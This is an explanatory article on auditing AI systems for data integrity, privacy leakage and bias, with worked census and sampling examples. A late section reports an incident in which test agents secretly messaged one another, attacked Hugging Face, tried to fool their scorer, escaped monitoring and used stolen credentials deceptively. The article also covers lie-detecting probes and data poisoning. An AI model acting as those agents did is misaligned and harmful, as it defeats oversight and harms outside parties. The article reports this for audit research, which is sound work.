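# Automated checking of AI systems for data integrity, privacy and bias

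## Data integrity, privacy and bias, and how each is checked

Automated checking of AI systems means testing an AI system, or the data behind it, with software that scores each item without a person judging it. The software may be a one-line rule, a statistical test or another AI model. Developers check many aspects of a system this way, and three of them directly affect the people whose details go into it or whose job or loan applications it helps decide. These are data integrity (whether the data is sound), privacy leakage (whether the system reveals facts about individuals) and bias (whether it treats groups of people unequally).

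### The parts of an AI system

An AI system is built from training data, such as text, images or records, in which a learning algorithm finds patterns. Training produces a model, which is a large set of numbers (weights) that turns an input into an output. The model runs within ordinary software. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists what an investigator may find in that software: the system prompt (standing instructions that reach the model before the user's question), stores of documents the model uses, logs, and records of the tools an AI agent has used. Once the system is deployed, users bring questions and habits that the developers did not plan for.

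In a tool that ranks job applicants, faults can enter at any of these points. The training data may list the wrong outcome for some past applicants, which is an integrity failure. A file converter that drops the second page of every CV is another, and it can do as much damage even after the model has passed its tests. The model may have memorised a sentence from one applicant's letter and repeat it to a stranger. Even if the model leaks nothing, the logs may keep every CV in a form that anyone with a staff login can read. Bias may come from training data with few applicants over 60, from the recruiter who sets the cut-off score, or from managers who overrule the tool for some candidates but not others.

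Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, argue that a model's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) gives only a limited view of the system, because failures also come from data collection and from how subsystems fit together. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that developers keep adjusting models and software while users change their behaviour, so a finding that was correct at the time of the test can become misleading within days or weeks.

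### Integrity, privacy and bias defined

Data has integrity when it is complete, correct, consistent, of known origin and free from tampering, to the degree its use requires. Data can have integrity without being useful. *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (TR 104 180, 2026), a technical report from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), gives an integrity score of 100% to data from a NASA simulation of wear in jet engines. The 20,631 records have no missing cells or duplicates, and every reading is within the expected physical range. But three of the 21 sensor columns never change value, so they contain no information about when an engine will fail.

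ETSI computes the score as the plain average of three shares: the non-empty cells among all cells, the valid values among the non-empty cells, and the records that break no rule among all records. A demonstration table of ten customers scores (0.94 + 0.89 + 0.90) / 3 = 91%, even though six of its rows contain a fault, including a customer aged 150 and a duplicate customer. A value counts as valid if it has the right form and falls in the right range, so recording a 53-year-old customer's age as 35 does not change the score.

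Privacy leakage is what a dataset or trained model lets someone learn about a particular person in the data. People often confuse it with secrecy, which concerns who can open a file. A hospital may keep its records secure and still publish a table of statistics, or release a model, from which a neighbour can work out a patient's diagnosis. A company's trade secrets need secrecy but may contain nothing about any individual. ETSI has a separate metric for each concept. Anonymity measures whether a recipient of the data can identify someone, and confidentiality measures whether controls such as encryption keep unauthorised people out.

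Bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats or represents groups of people, measured by a stated metric. Inaccuracy is something else. Suppose a lender's model makes ten mistakes per hundred applicants in each of two groups. In one group all ten are sound borrowers whom the model turned down; in the other all ten are bad risks whom it accepted. Accuracy is 90% for both, and one group has plainly fared worse. (Statisticians also use "bias" for any consistent error of measurement. One ETSI example is an air-quality sensor that reads 0.62 micrograms per cubic metre too low on average, which has nothing to do with groups of people.)

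The words "by a stated metric" are needed because whether a system counts as biased can depend on the metric. Vadlamani and colleagues describe such a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants as future offenders at a different rate from others, and argued that this was discrimination. The developer replied that the tool was calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. Both sides used the same data but different metrics, and many other metrics exist.

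### Checks, audits and assurance

A check produces a result, such as a count of 4,262 empty cells in a table. Whether that result is good or bad depends on what somebody has claimed about the table. An audit addresses this question by systematically examining a system against a stated standard. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes the auditor as weighing evidence against a claim, a scope (which components the audit covers) and criteria for deciding whether the claim holds. Test results are one type of evidence, along with logs, documentation and development records.

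Assurance is the justified confidence that checks can give people who rely on a system. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces the word to accountancy and describes a process of measuring, evaluating and communicating. It calls for an agreed standard, since "without standards we have advice, not assurance." Communication is easy to neglect, but even a sound audit provides no assurance if its results aren't shared.

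A check on the hiring tool might compute what percentage of women and what percentage of men it shortlists. An auditor would want to know whether the test applicants resembled real ones, whether the tested version is the one on sale, and whether the result supports the vendor's claim of equal treatment. An employer has assurance when it has good reason to rely on the answers to these questions.

Authors disagree about who may call their work an audit. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines audits as independent but also discusses internal audits, which outsiders tend to distrust, partly because companies rarely publish the results. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) suggests using "evaluation" or "assurance" instead when a product team examines its own product. That makes assurance the weaker term, the reverse of British official usage. Brundage and colleagues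 propose four AI Assurance Levels instead of a yes-or-no answer. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor can rule out material deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues do not consider the top two levels feasible yet. When "audit" covers work by either insiders or outsiders, readers have to find out who did the work before deciding how far to trust it.

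### Five degrees of automation

Software can do anywhere from a little of the checking to nearly all of it. The table lists five degrees of automation and the decisions a person still makes at each.

| Degree | What the software does | Example | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Applies a condition that someone has written | Flag any customer older than 100 | The condition, and what to do with real exceptions |
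| Statistical test | Compares a measured quantity with what chance or a reference would produce | Compare shortlisting rates for two groups | The quantity, the groups, and how large a difference matters |
| Trained classifier | Sorts new items after learning from labelled examples | Find names and addresses in free text | The labels, and the score that triggers a flag |
| AI judge | A language model scores data or outputs against written instructions | Grade chatbot replies for stereotypes | The instructions, and whether the scores match human judgement closely enough |
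| Auditing agent | A language model chooses its own queries and tools to look for faults | Probe a chatbot for customers' details | The goal, the limits on its access, and which reported faults are real |

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, and anyone can read it, but it misses errors its writer did not foresee. For example, under one of ETSI's rules, a person who has never married cannot have the relationship "husband" or "wife". That rule does not catch a man's age being wrong by ten years.

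Statistical tests estimate how likely chance alone is to produce a gap as large as the one observed. In another ETSI example, a screening tool selects 80 of 100 applicants from one postal area and 56 of 100 from another. If the two areas had equal selection rates, the standard error of the difference (its typical size from chance alone) would be about 0.066. The observed gap of 0.24 is 3.6 times that, and chance would produce a gap so large in fewer than one sample in a thousand. With only five applicants from each area, selecting four from one and three from the other would be almost no evidence of a difference. Vadlamani and colleagues want auditors to treat all auditing this way, as monitoring a system for violations under uncertainty. Auditors still have to decide which areas to compare and whether a real gap is large enough to act on.

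A classifier depends on the people who labelled its examples. ETSI shows ten labels from a set of road images, three of which disagree with an expert reference. Two name the wrong kind of vehicle, and one has a loosely drawn box. A classifier trained on such labels would learn the errors too, and an evaluation against the same labels would count those errors as correct.

An AI judge relies on a written instruction instead of labels. People can change the instruction in minutes, but a small change of wording may also shift the scores. An auditing agent also draws up the list of things to test. It may write its own fixed rules or run its own statistical tests, and someone must then work out what it left untested. Vadlamani and colleagues ask "who audits the auditor?" when discussing safety tests in which one AI model audits another.

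### What the checker can see

With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a system and observe the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the system's internals, such as its weights and the intermediate results it computes for a given input (activations). *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* adds a third type, outside-the-box access, which covers code, documentation, data and the developer's test results.

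"Grey-box" access falls between white-box and black-box access, but the term's meaning varies, so two "grey-box audits" could have examined entirely different things. Brundage and colleagues use it to mean a partial view into the model, for example its written reasoning or the raw scores from which it picks each word. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, it means access to a deployed system's logs, system prompts and document stores, but not to the weights or training data. A business that rents another company's model has this kind of access.

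Sources also differ on how they classify training data. Brundage and colleagues count it as part of white-box access, while *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* treats it as separate. The difference matters for integrity because an auditor who has all of a model's weights but none of its training data cannot count the duplicates in that data.

According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a company's own teams typically have white-box access, trusted third parties have grey-box access, and regulators have one or the other. Outside researchers, civil society groups and ordinary users typically have only black-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, by contrast, describes the typical black-box investigator as a regulator or response team that arrives after an incident and depends on the model's owner for anything more. *Expanding External Access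 To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels that pair access with information, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information.

How much an auditor can learn from a system's outputs alone depends on the property being checked. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Outputs are concrete evidence about the actual system, queries are easy to repeat, and the method works whatever the model's internal design. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit needs more, which is compatible with the first view because a minimum need not be enough. Queries are well suited to checking for bias, since an auditor can submit pairs of applications that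 differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the rankings. They can also prove that a model leaks private data, but they can't rule it out. One reply that contains a real patient's details proves a leak, while even ten thousand clean replies don't show that the next one will be clean. Diakopoulos adds that outputs are not enough to assess the robustness of a model's guardrails. An auditor who has the weights can train the model further and see whether the guardrails survive.

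### A worked example with 32,561 census records

ETSI's technical report, published in May 2026, defines 18 metrics of data quality and explains how to calculate each. The report is not binding, and ETSI recommends turning its definitions into a formal specification. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) sorts the metrics into four groups: basic soundness, usability, fairness and privacy. The working group has also built an open-source tool that scores a dataset against all 18.

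ETSI tried eight of them on the Adult dataset, an extract from the 1994 US census database that researchers have long used to practise prediction. The part that ETSI scored has 32,561 records. Each record gives 14 attributes of one person, such as age, occupation and hours worked, and a label showing whether the person's annual income exceeds $50,000.

| Metric | Calculation | Result | What people had to supply |
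|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 1 − 4,262 / (32,561 × 14) | 99.1% | The knowledge that "?" marks a missing value |
| Uniqueness | 1 − 24 / 32,561 | 99.93% | A definition of a duplicate |
| Consistency | Records that satisfy the rules / all records | 100% | Two rules, on marriage and on age |
| Anonymity | Risk = 1 / k, with k = 1 | 100% risk | The attributes an attacker might know |
| Representation bias | 10.9% / 30.6% | 0.36 | The groups, the favourable outcome, the 0.8 threshold |
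| Label quality | 153 / 153 | 100% | A rule linking capital gains to income |
| Confidentiality | Protected records / sensitive records | 0% | A decision on which fields are sensitive |
| Coverage | 5 / 5 | 100% | A list of the racial categories to expect |

Completeness seems the most mechanical of the eight to check, but it still requires knowing how the dataset marks missing values. The score is one minus the share of cells that are missing, where the total number of cells is the number of records N times the number of attributes M, here 455,854. This dataset marks a gap with a question mark, so software that looked only for empty cells would have reported 100%. The overall score also hides that nearly all the gaps are in two columns. About one record in eighteen has no occupation, which is a serious problem for anyone studying occupations.

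Uniqueness and coverage depend on similar choices. The records have no identity number, so ETSI counted two records as duplicates if all their columns matched. It found 24 such pairs, some of which may be different people with the same answers. Coverage reached 100% because each of the five racial categories in ETSI's list occurs at least once in the data, and the measure doesn't take into account how many people are in each category.

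ETSI checked anonymity using k-anonymity. An analyst picks the quasi-identifiers, which are attributes that do not name anyone but that an outsider might know, and groups all records that share the same values on them. The size of the smallest group is k, and the risk of picking out a person in that group is R = 1/k. Keeping the risk to 5% or less therefore requires k to be at least 20. ETSI chose age, race, sex and native country, and found at least one group of a single person, so k = 1 and R = 100%. ETSI gives the example of a 90-year-old man from South Korea.

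That 100% is the risk for the most exposed person in the table, and it does not show how many others are equally exposed. It also assumes the attacker knows that the target is in the table. Without that knowledge, a match is less certain, because a man who is unique among 32,561 records may have several counterparts in the rest of the country. A higher k can still leave private information exposed. In ETSI's small health table, two people in their forties share a postal area, so k = 2 for them, and ETSI puts the chance of learning their medical condition at 50%. But both have flu, so anyone who knows that a neighbour is one of the two learns the diagnosis with certainty. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change a computation's result, does not depend on assumptions about what the attacker knows.

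The confidentiality score is 0% because family relationships and a census weighting figure appear in plain text. The Adult data is public and its users want plain text, so the score is a failure only if someone has decided that these fields should be masked.

ETSI could not compute true accuracy because it had no ground truth, such as tax records to compare with each person's stated income. Public datasets rarely include one. The label check was a partial substitute. It tested whether everyone with capital gains above $50,000 had the high-income label, and all 153 such people did. They make up less than 0.5% of the table, and the other 32,408 labels remain unverified. The census exercise supports ETSI's conclusion that assessing data quality "is not a mechanical process but a context-aware discipline".

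The disparate impact ratio is the figure most open to misreading. It is the rate of a favourable outcome in a protected group divided by the rate in a reference group. ETSI took women as the protected group, men as the reference group, and an income above $50,000 as the favourable outcome. The table has 1,179 high earners among 10,771 women (10.9%) and 6,662 among 21,790 men (30.6%), which gives a ratio of 0.36. By custom, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. This threshold comes from US federal guidance on hiring, where it is called the four-fifths rule. It may soon lose some official backing. In October 2026, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's decades-old hiring guidelines had gone to the White House for review.

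The ratio depends on how the analyst frames the outcome. If the analyst instead counts people with incomes at or below $50,000 in the same records, the shares are 69.4% of men and 89.1% of women. The smaller share divided by the larger is 0.78, just under the threshold. ETSI classifies the ratio under "representation bias", but the ratio does not measure how many women the data contains. Women make up a third of the records, and the ratio would be the same if they made up a tenth.

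The ratio of 0.36 describes a difference in recorded incomes in one extract from the 1994 census, with no allowance for hours, age or occupation, so it does not show that any model is unfair. In the screening example, where the ratio was 0.70, a tool decided who got an interview, whereas no tool decided the incomes in the census. A model that learns from these records may well reproduce the gap, which is a good reason to test it. The tester would have to state beforehand which difference would count as unfair, run the model on a suitable set of people, and compare its predictions and errors for women and men.

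## Does manual review fail as AI systems grow?

At ten seconds a record, one person could read all 32,561 records in ETSI's census table in about 90 hours. The text used to train a large language model would take far longer, and developers keep changing their systems. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) describes a crisis in checking AI, in which organisations have too few auditors, too little time and too little usable evidence for the systems they now run.

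The claim that human reviewers cannot keep up with growing AI systems combines arguments about six things: the volume of data, the rarity of some faults, the number of groups to compare, faults that arise between components, the speed of change, and properties that nobody can observe by reading. Some of these have little to do with size, and sampling is a good way to handle volume, the most familiar of them.

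### Volume

FineWeb2 is a public collection of web text in more than a thousand languages. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, counted 26,470,482 documents in its Slovak part, with an average length of 438 words. That makes about 11.6 billion words in a language with five million speakers. Suppose a reader manages 238 words a minute, a common estimate for adults reading silently, and works 1,800 hours a year. The time needed is

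26,470,482 × 438 / (238 × 60 × 1,800) ≈ 450 person-years.

But a reader can find out whether something is wrong without reading everything. If a fault affects a share p of the documents and a reader picks n of them at random, the chance that none of them has the fault is (1 − p)^n. Reducing that chance to 5% requires n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p when p is small, because ln 0.05 is about −3. The formula does not depend on the size of the collection. Machine-written pages from a single network of sites make up 5.32% of the Slovak documents. A random sample of 55 documents would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those pages, and would take less than two hours to read.

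Estimating how common a fault is takes more reading, but again the amount hardly depends on the size of the collection. A random sample of 1,000 documents, which would take about 31 hours to read, would estimate the 5.32% rate to within roughly 1.4 percentage points, whether the collection held 26 million documents or 26 billion.

This works only if the sample is random and the reader recognises the fault. A single page from a network of machine-written sites may look like an ordinary web page. If a reader spots only a share s of the faulty documents, the required sample grows to 3/(p × s). Someone who recognised one such page in four would need to read about 225 documents, which would still take a day.

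### Rare faults

The same formula gives much larger numbers for rare faults. The table uses the average length of a Slovak document and assumes the reader recognises every fault.

| Share of documents with the fault | Documents to read for a 95% chance of seeing one | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 5.32% | 55 | 1.7 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 9 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 92 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 5 person-years |
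| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 51 person-years |

A one-in-a-million fault would affect about 26 of the Slovak documents. That many duplicates would do no harm, but 26 hospital letters would be a serious privacy problem. An attacker who plants documents to change a model's behaviour (data poisoning) may also need only a small number. Rare faults can also be frequent in total. For example, a chatbot that gives 100 million replies a day would produce a one-in-a-million fault about 100 times a day.

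Reviewers can, however, narrow the collection before they sample it. Suppose a search tool picks out 1% of the collection that contains all the faulty documents. The fault is then a hundred times more common in that 1%, and the required sample falls from 3 million documents to 30,000, about half a year's reading for one person. This makes rare faults easier to find, but it depends on software to do the narrowing and on someone knowing a sign of the fault. A search for hospital letterheads, for example, misses letters without them. If nobody has anticipated a rare fault, reviewers have nothing to search for, and reading at random would take decades.

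### What 51 volunteers found in 205 collections

Another way to find faults that are rare overall is to split a collection into parts and sample each one. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) manually reviewed five public datasets of multilingual web text this way, dividing them by language into 205 smaller collections (corpora). They drew up to 100 random lines from each corpus and recruited 51 volunteers to label them. Each line went to one volunteer, who labelled it as correct, in the wrong language, or not language at all. For datasets that pair sentences with translations, the volunteers also marked wrong translations.

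The volunteers labelled about 21,000 of the roughly 18 billion lines in the five datasets. Labelling a sample took from under two minutes, for a native speaker reading clean English, to two hours, for someone reading an unfamiliar language with a dictionary. Even at two hours each, the 205 samples would have taken only 410 hours.

Fifteen of the samples contained no correct sentences, and fewer than half the sentences were usable in 87. In mC4, a dataset that researchers had used to train a language model, much of the "Hawaiian" text was really Twi, a language of Ghana. The averages help explain why most of these problems had gone unreported. Kreutzer and colleagues rated mC4 as 92.66% correct when they weighted each language by its size, but 72.40% when they weighted every language equally. More than 63% of mC4's sentences come from eight large languages with nearly perfect text, so a random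 sample of the whole dataset would have looked fine.

Many volunteers did not speak the language they were judging. On CCAligned, a dataset of translated web pages, non-speakers agreed with speakers on 79% of decisions about whether a line was correct, and on 66% when there were six labels to choose from. Reviewers who are wrong a fifth of the time can tell that most of a corpus is bad, but they cannot reliably measure a 5% error rate.

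Some errors were hard to spot without reading closely. One pair matched an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK with a Dutch sentence naming Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. Both sentences are fluent and were true at the time, but the Dutch sentence is not a translation of the English one.

The automatic tools available then did worse than the volunteers. When Kreutzer and colleagues ran a standard language identifier over the labelled CCAligned lines, its average precision was only 40.6%. They also trained a stronger identifier and used it to filter the worst corpora. This raised the median share of text in the right language from 13.8% to 43.9%, but it also discarded most of the good sentences, a 77.5% loss in recall. Similar software had originally sorted the text into languages, so running more of it was no substitute for manual review.

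These results describe the tools of 2021. Manual audits have kept some of their value since, and Šuppa and colleagues cite single-language audits from 2026 that were still worthwhile. They object that such an audit describes a corpus at one moment, cannot be rerun on the next version, and takes expert time in proportion to the work. That time depends on the number of languages and releases, not the number of documents. Reading 100 documents of average length in each of a thousand languages would take about 1.7 person-years per release, and finding readers for all those languages would probably be harder than paying them. The samples are also small, so a fault in 1% of lines has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 100.

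### Combinations of attributes

The number of comparisons can grow even when the data does not. Suppose a lender records ten yes/no attributes of each applicant, such as whether the person is over 60, is a woman or rents their home. To define a subgroup, a reviewer can require a yes on each attribute, require a no, or ignore it, which gives 3^10 combinations. Excluding the one that ignores every attribute, and so includes everybody, leaves 3^10 − 1 = 59,048 subgroups. An eleventh attribute would roughly triple that number.

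Checking one attribute at a time can miss a large difference. For example, a lender might have 400 applicants, with 100 in each of four groups, and approve 60 of the younger women, 40 of the older women, 40 of the younger men and 60 of the older men. The approval rate would then be 50% for women, men, younger applicants and older applicants. A reviewer who compared only those rates would report equal treatment, although the lender approved older men much more often than older women.

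Checking all 59,048 subgroups takes less reading than it might seem, because each applicant belongs to 1,023 of them at once. Ten yes/no attributes have 1,024 complete combinations, and reviewing 100 applicants with each combination would put at least 100 people into every subgroup. That comes to 102,400 files, or nearly five person-years at five minutes a file, which a large lender could afford.

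Some subgroups may have no applicants. If the 32,561 people in the census table were spread evenly over 1,024 combinations, each would contain about 32 people, but real populations are much less even, so most subgroups would be tiny. Many would also be of no interest to anyone. A reviewer who knows how lenders have treated people in the past may do better with a dozen well-chosen groups than software does with all of them, because a search through thousands of small groups also turns up gaps that arose by chance. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, also cite earlier work showing that auditing fairness across subgroups is computationally difficult.

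So the number of combinations is a good reason to let software do the counting. People still have to decide which groups matter, and anyone who relies on the result needs to know which groups were left out.

### Faults between components

In the hiring tool from the previous section, a file converter dropped the second page of every CV. Testing the converter and the ranking model separately may miss this fault, which appears only when they work together. The converter may pass its test because the text it produces is clean, and the ranking model may pass because its testers fed it complete CVs.

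Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed how AI audits deal with such faults. They screened 4,259 documents, most of them from database searches in November 2024, and found 58 that treated the integration of a system's parts as central. They sort the places where integration can fail into three types, with examples from medicine:

- Between components of one system: patient records may pick up formatting errors on their way into a diagnostic model.
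- Between a system and its surroundings: doctors may use a tool's recommendations in ways its developers did not expect when deciding whom to treat first.
- Between several AI systems: one company's language model may summarise patient records, and another model may use the summaries to predict risk.

Few of the 58 documents offered much help with these faults. Thirty-eight proposed a method or concept instead of applying an existing one. Forty assessed technical performance, usually of the model alone, but only six assessed whether connected parts were compatible. Audits of several connected AI systems tended to examine the supplier's model and the customer's application separately, and the two companies rarely worked together to trace a problem from one to the other. Davis and colleagues also cite a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and 3% targeted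 the full system.

This is strong evidence that auditors often test the wrong unit. It is weaker evidence against manual review, because an automated test of the converter alone would miss the lost page just as a human reviewer would. Davis and colleagues take their model of good practice from aviation, where independent auditors follow a set standard and test the whole system for system-level faults. They also take their warning from aviation. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after Boeing updated the control software without adequate review and did not train pilots to counter its errors. A manual check could have revealed the gap in training by asking pilots what they knew about the software.

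Size does matter once a system has many parts. Ten components form 45 pairs, and if each component has an old and a new version, there are 1,024 possible configurations. Software can run the same test on every configuration overnight, but a person still has to specify what the whole system should do. In the hiring tool, someone has to think to check that page two arrives.

### Change

An audit report describes the version the auditor examined, but Vadlamani and colleagues note that AI companies compete by releasing new versions quickly. If a developer released a new model every two weeks, a month-long audit would be out of date before it was finished. Lupo and colleagues say AI agents make the problem worse, because an organisation may start and stop them faster than anyone can schedule a review. They want organisations to monitor continuously, as security teams already do for computer networks.

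Their evidence for this is mostly a comparison of methods. They rated 13 AI auditing frameworks against their own benchmark and found that the frameworks relied on documents and lacked automation. Their own framework reached the level they call "posture-ready" on the same benchmark. The comparison shows that existing frameworks require periodic paperwork, but it does not measure how many faults human auditors miss when a system changes, or how many a continuous monitor would catch.

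Auditors may also not need to start again with every release. Much of a system may stay the same between versions, so they can concentrate on what has changed. They can also examine the developer's release process, including which tests the company runs, who may overrule a failed test, and whether anyone has done so. Findings about that process can remain valid for several versions, as long as the company keeps following it.

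Even so, users change their behaviour between releases, and repairs change the system. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that when an audit finds a fault in a system already in use, the developer has to correct it quickly, with no time to retrain the whole model. Someone then has to check each patch, and an automated test takes little effort to repeat. This need for repeated checks is the strongest argument from growth for automation, at least for faults that developers can write a test for in advance.

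### What reading cannot show

Reviewers cannot detect some properties of an AI system by reading, even when the system is small. A person can read a private letter in the training data and still not know whether the model has memorised it, and replies that don't reveal the letter cannot rule this out. A tester has to run an experiment, such as comparing the model's behaviour on records that were in its training data with its behaviour on records that were not.

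Bias can be just as hard to see in single cases. Each of a hundred rejected loan applications may look reasonable on its own, so a reviewer has to compare rejection rates between groups to find unequal treatment.

Goyal and colleagues trained about 1,500 small yes-or-no classifiers and simulated a dishonest developer who sometimes reports a model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor sent. The auditor was a small neural network, called a probe, whose task was to tell honest answers from swapped ones. The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen swapped answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When the probe was given only the yes-or-no answers, it scored about 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of queries. It improved when it was also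 given the model's raw scores and internal activations.

Manual review fails in these cases regardless of the system's size. A model trained on a thousand letters can memorise one of them as invisibly as a model trained on a billion. Reading is the wrong method here, so hiring more readers would not help.

### Access and independence

Outside checks may also fall short when auditors have enough time to read everything, because companies may withhold what they need to see or choose who does the checking. Davis and colleagues found access to be a recurring constraint in their 58 documents. Nearly three quarters used an internal approach to auditing, and most lacked an external, independent auditor. Even with enough staff and data, an internal team may be unable to give outsiders an independent opinion.

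Goyal and colleagues tested how far other resources can make up for missing access. They ran two experiments besides the one with swapped answers. In each, they varied how much of the model's internals the probe could access, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how large it was.

One of these experiments estimated the gap between two groups in a classifier's average predictions. Here, more queries and a larger probe helped most. For reasonably large probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access to the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which an auditor can already see with black-box access.

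The other experiment used probes to detect lies in the replies of four large language models, and access mattered much more there. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to the models' internal layers, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.90. With 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer, they averaged 0.92, so thirty times as much data did not quite make up for the missing layer. With full access and all the data, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds.

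Whether access is the main obstacle therefore depends on the property being checked. An outside auditor may do better to ask for more queries than for the model's weights when running a simple bias check, but the weights are worth pressing hard for when the aim is to detect deception. Goyal and colleagues varied the size of a neural network, not the number of people or hours, so their experiments provide no direct evidence about labour, and a real investigation is more informative on that point.

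### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. It meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages on an internal server, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of them had been given impossible tasks by accident, and they seem to have been looking mainly for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. OpenAI's monitoring software did not alert the staff running the test. The company learned of the breach a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

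OpenAI then let in three outside researchers, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they spent six days on OpenAI's premises and worked on seven agreed questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The agreement excluded other questions, such as how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the breach extended. The researchers could not query the model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had shut that model down and said its own researchers could not use it either. The three could request data but not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

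Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation of the breach. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions others who helped validate key findings, including the security company CrowdStrike, but OpenAI had engaged them as its own advisers.

At first, access to transcripts was the bigger constraint. The researchers spent their first four days with about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out what was missing, and for the last two days OpenAI provided another 1,196 transcripts, found through a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Some of these were already in the first set. The researchers write that both return visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise the report.

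With the additional access, the researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. Even if the transcripts averaged only a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, one person would need about 38 years to read the transcripts alone. Sampling helped with some questions. For example, the researchers traced 100 random messages back to their senders to estimate how much of the agents' activity the transcripts covered. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

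Sampling was less useful for reconstructing who had told whom to do what over several days. For that, the researchers relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and used about $400,000 in free computing credits. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. One agent in the incident had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

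GPT-5.6 Sol had also been the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have. They believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its errors. They also write that nobody could have done a similar investigation in six days without AI.

Independence was a separate difficulty. The researchers took no payment beyond the credits, but they acknowledge knowing that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected some of their decisions in drafting and negotiating the text, although they stand by their conclusions. More readers or better software would not have removed that pressure, because OpenAI decided whether there would be an outside investigation.

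Their report also leaves open how the behaviour arose during training and whether OpenAI's remedies would work. METR has said an investigation covering such questions could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such an investigation would need more time and deeper access than the three researchers had.

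## Checking data integrity in collections too large to read

Software can check every record in a collection against the same condition, and repeat the check whenever new data arrives. This works well for faults that people can describe exactly. Duplicates, wrong labels and planted documents are harder to describe in advance, so developers look for them by comparing records with one another or with a model's predictions. Researchers have begun to use AI agents to look for faults that nobody has thought of.

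### Tests written in advance

Programmers write unit tests, short programs that check whether a piece of code still behaves as intended. Schelter, Lange and colleagues (2018), in *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification*, brought the idea to data at Amazon. Users of their system state what the data should look like, and the system works out which counts and averages it needs to compute. One example is a video service whose machines log what customers watch. Before anyone uses the logs, the tests check, among other things, that:

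- every record has a customer number and a title;
- the logs contain no more distinct titles than the service offers;
- every viewing starts before it ends;
- the number of new records is within three standard deviations of its past average (a larger gap triggers a warning, and a gap of more than four an error);
- a model can predict a customer's country from the postcode and city with 99% precision.

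The test on the number of records catches a fault that can't be seen in any single record. If half the machines stop sending logs, every record that does arrive may still be valid. The prediction test looks for values that are possible but wrong. Schelter and colleagues give the example of a red product listed as blue. A list of permitted colours would include blue, but a model that predicts the colour from the product's description might give a different colour.

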